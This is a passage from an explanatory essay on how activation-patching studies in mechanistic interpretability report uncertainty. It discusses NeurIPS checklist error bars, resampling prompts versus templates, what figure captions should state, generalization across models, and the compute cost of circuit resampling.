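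Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, searched the text of papers from ICLR 2017, another large conference. Of 194 papers, 11 contained the phrase "confidence interval" and 11 contained terms for hypothesis testing, about 6% each. A text search misses error bars under another name and counts papers that mention an interval without reporting one, so the 6% isn't comparable with the 32%.

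Neither percentage is a good guess for patching today, because both describe papers from 2017, most of which trained new models. Bajgar and colleagues were mainly worried that a model's performance varies between training runs, whereas most patching experiments study a single trained model.

### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

NeurIPS now requires authors to state in a checklist whether their paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors should answer yes if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims. They should also state the type of error bar, how they calculated it, what assumptions they made, and which source of variation it captures.

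These are good rules, but their examples of variation, which include the train-test split, random initialization and the overall run, suit experiments that train a model. A patching researcher could follow the rules by repeating an experiment with several random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices). The resulting error bar would cover only the variation from choices that the seed controls.

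Suppose the effect of patching a head has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across prompts, and a researcher measures the effect on 25 independent prompts with five seeds. The standard error due to the choice of prompts is 0.10 logits.

- If the prompts stay the same and the experiment has no other random step, all five averages are identical. The error bar is zero.
- If the seed changes the noise that corrupts the prompts, the bar shows the variation between noise draws. It still leaves out the choice of prompts.
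- If the seed draws 25 new prompts from the same templates, the five averages have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The bar now covers the choice of names and objects, but not the choice of templates.

In each case the authors might answer yes. Only the third design measures sampling error over prompts, and its caption still has to distinguish the 0.10 for one set of 25 prompts from the standard error of the average over all 125, which is about 0.045.

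### What a patching figure should state

Király and colleagues recommend that authors state the situations to which a result generalizes. Joshi and colleagues provide a checklist for authors to name the quantity they measured, the alternatives they haven't ruled out and the limits of the claim. Méloux and colleagues want authors to report circuit stability, justify their settings and test how the result changes with the corruption. When they corrupted prompts with random noise in GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a noise amplitude of about 0.2, so a circuit found at one amplitude may not represent those found at others.

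Combined with the statistical requirements of patching, these recommendations give a list short enough for a caption and a few lines of text:

- The model, and the population of prompts that the claim is about, including any filter such as "facts the model already knows".
- The number of prompt pairs, the number of templates, and how many pairs each template supplied.
- The corruption, the direction of patching and the output metric, with its unit.
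- The unit that the researcher resampled or treated as independent: pairs, templates, noise draws or whole runs.
- The type of interval and its level, or a clear label if the bars show a standard deviation.
- The number of components tested, including those that the figure leaves out, and the correction if there was one.
- Which prompts the researcher used to choose components, layers or settings, and which ones to measure the final effect.

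A caption for an invented heatmap might read:

> This figure shows the average change in logit difference when we replace the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads with its output on the corrupted prompt. We used 200 indirect-object pairs, five from each of 40 templates. For outlined heads, the 95% confidence interval for the average change excludes zero. We computed the intervals by bootstrapping over templates, and they hold for all 144 heads at once. We re-measured the five strongest heads on 40 new templates.

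The model belongs in the list because researchers sample models as well as prompts. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that researchers who study one model often aim to draw conclusions about language models in general, without saying which population of models they mean. Trott examined attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine random seeds each. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in all of the models, but their positions in the network varied more. Even a million prompts through GPT-2 small can't show that another model has a head with the same role in the same place. To support a claim about models in general, researchers need to test several models and treat the model as the unit of analysis.

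For circuits, the figure should also show how much the result varies between datasets, preferably for each template separately, as Wu and colleagues do. A single average over templates could hide a template where the circuits barely overlap.

### Objections to reporting all this

Reporting uncertainty for a single component takes almost no extra computation, because the experiment has already produced an effect for every prompt. Storing those effects for 144 heads and 500 prompts means keeping 72,000 numbers, which take up less than a megabyte. For all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, it means keeping 16 million numbers, or about 65 megabytes. Measuring more templates takes time and more model runs, but a paper can report how many templates it used without any extra runs.

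Uncertainty is harder to estimate for whole circuits. A gradient method such as EAP scores every edge on every prompt, so a researcher can store the scores, resample them and select the edges again without running the model. Only measuring the faithfulness of each new circuit requires more runs. ACDC has to repeat its search for each resample, and at about five hours per run, 100 resamples would take about 500 hours. In that case the objection about compute is fair, and three independent draws of prompts, the minimum that Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend, are a reasonable compromise. Three circuits can reveal serious instability, though they measure it only roughly.

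Even an exploratory sweep that only produces a shortlist of heads should report the number of prompts and some measure of spread, because other researchers will use it to decide which heads to study next. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist should not discourage exploratory work or make it harder to publish, and the same should apply to statistical reporting. The caption should also label the sweep as exploratory, since readers often see a heatmap without the surrounding text.

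Large effects often don't need a significance test. A p-value would add nothing for the strongest indirect-object head in the data of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, for example, but readers can tell that only because the paper gives the standard error. The same figure also shows weaker heads, and readers can't compare two of them properly without knowing how precise the estimates are. An effect that is large compared with the variation between names can still be uncertain if it was measured on only three templates.

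A required statement can become a formality. Lin and Liu consider this objection to their own proposal and reply that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate. A more practical safeguard for patching is to publish the effect of every component on every prompt, with each prompt's template labeled. Readers could then calculate an interval for their own claim, resample templates instead of prompts, or compare two heads on the same prompt pairs.
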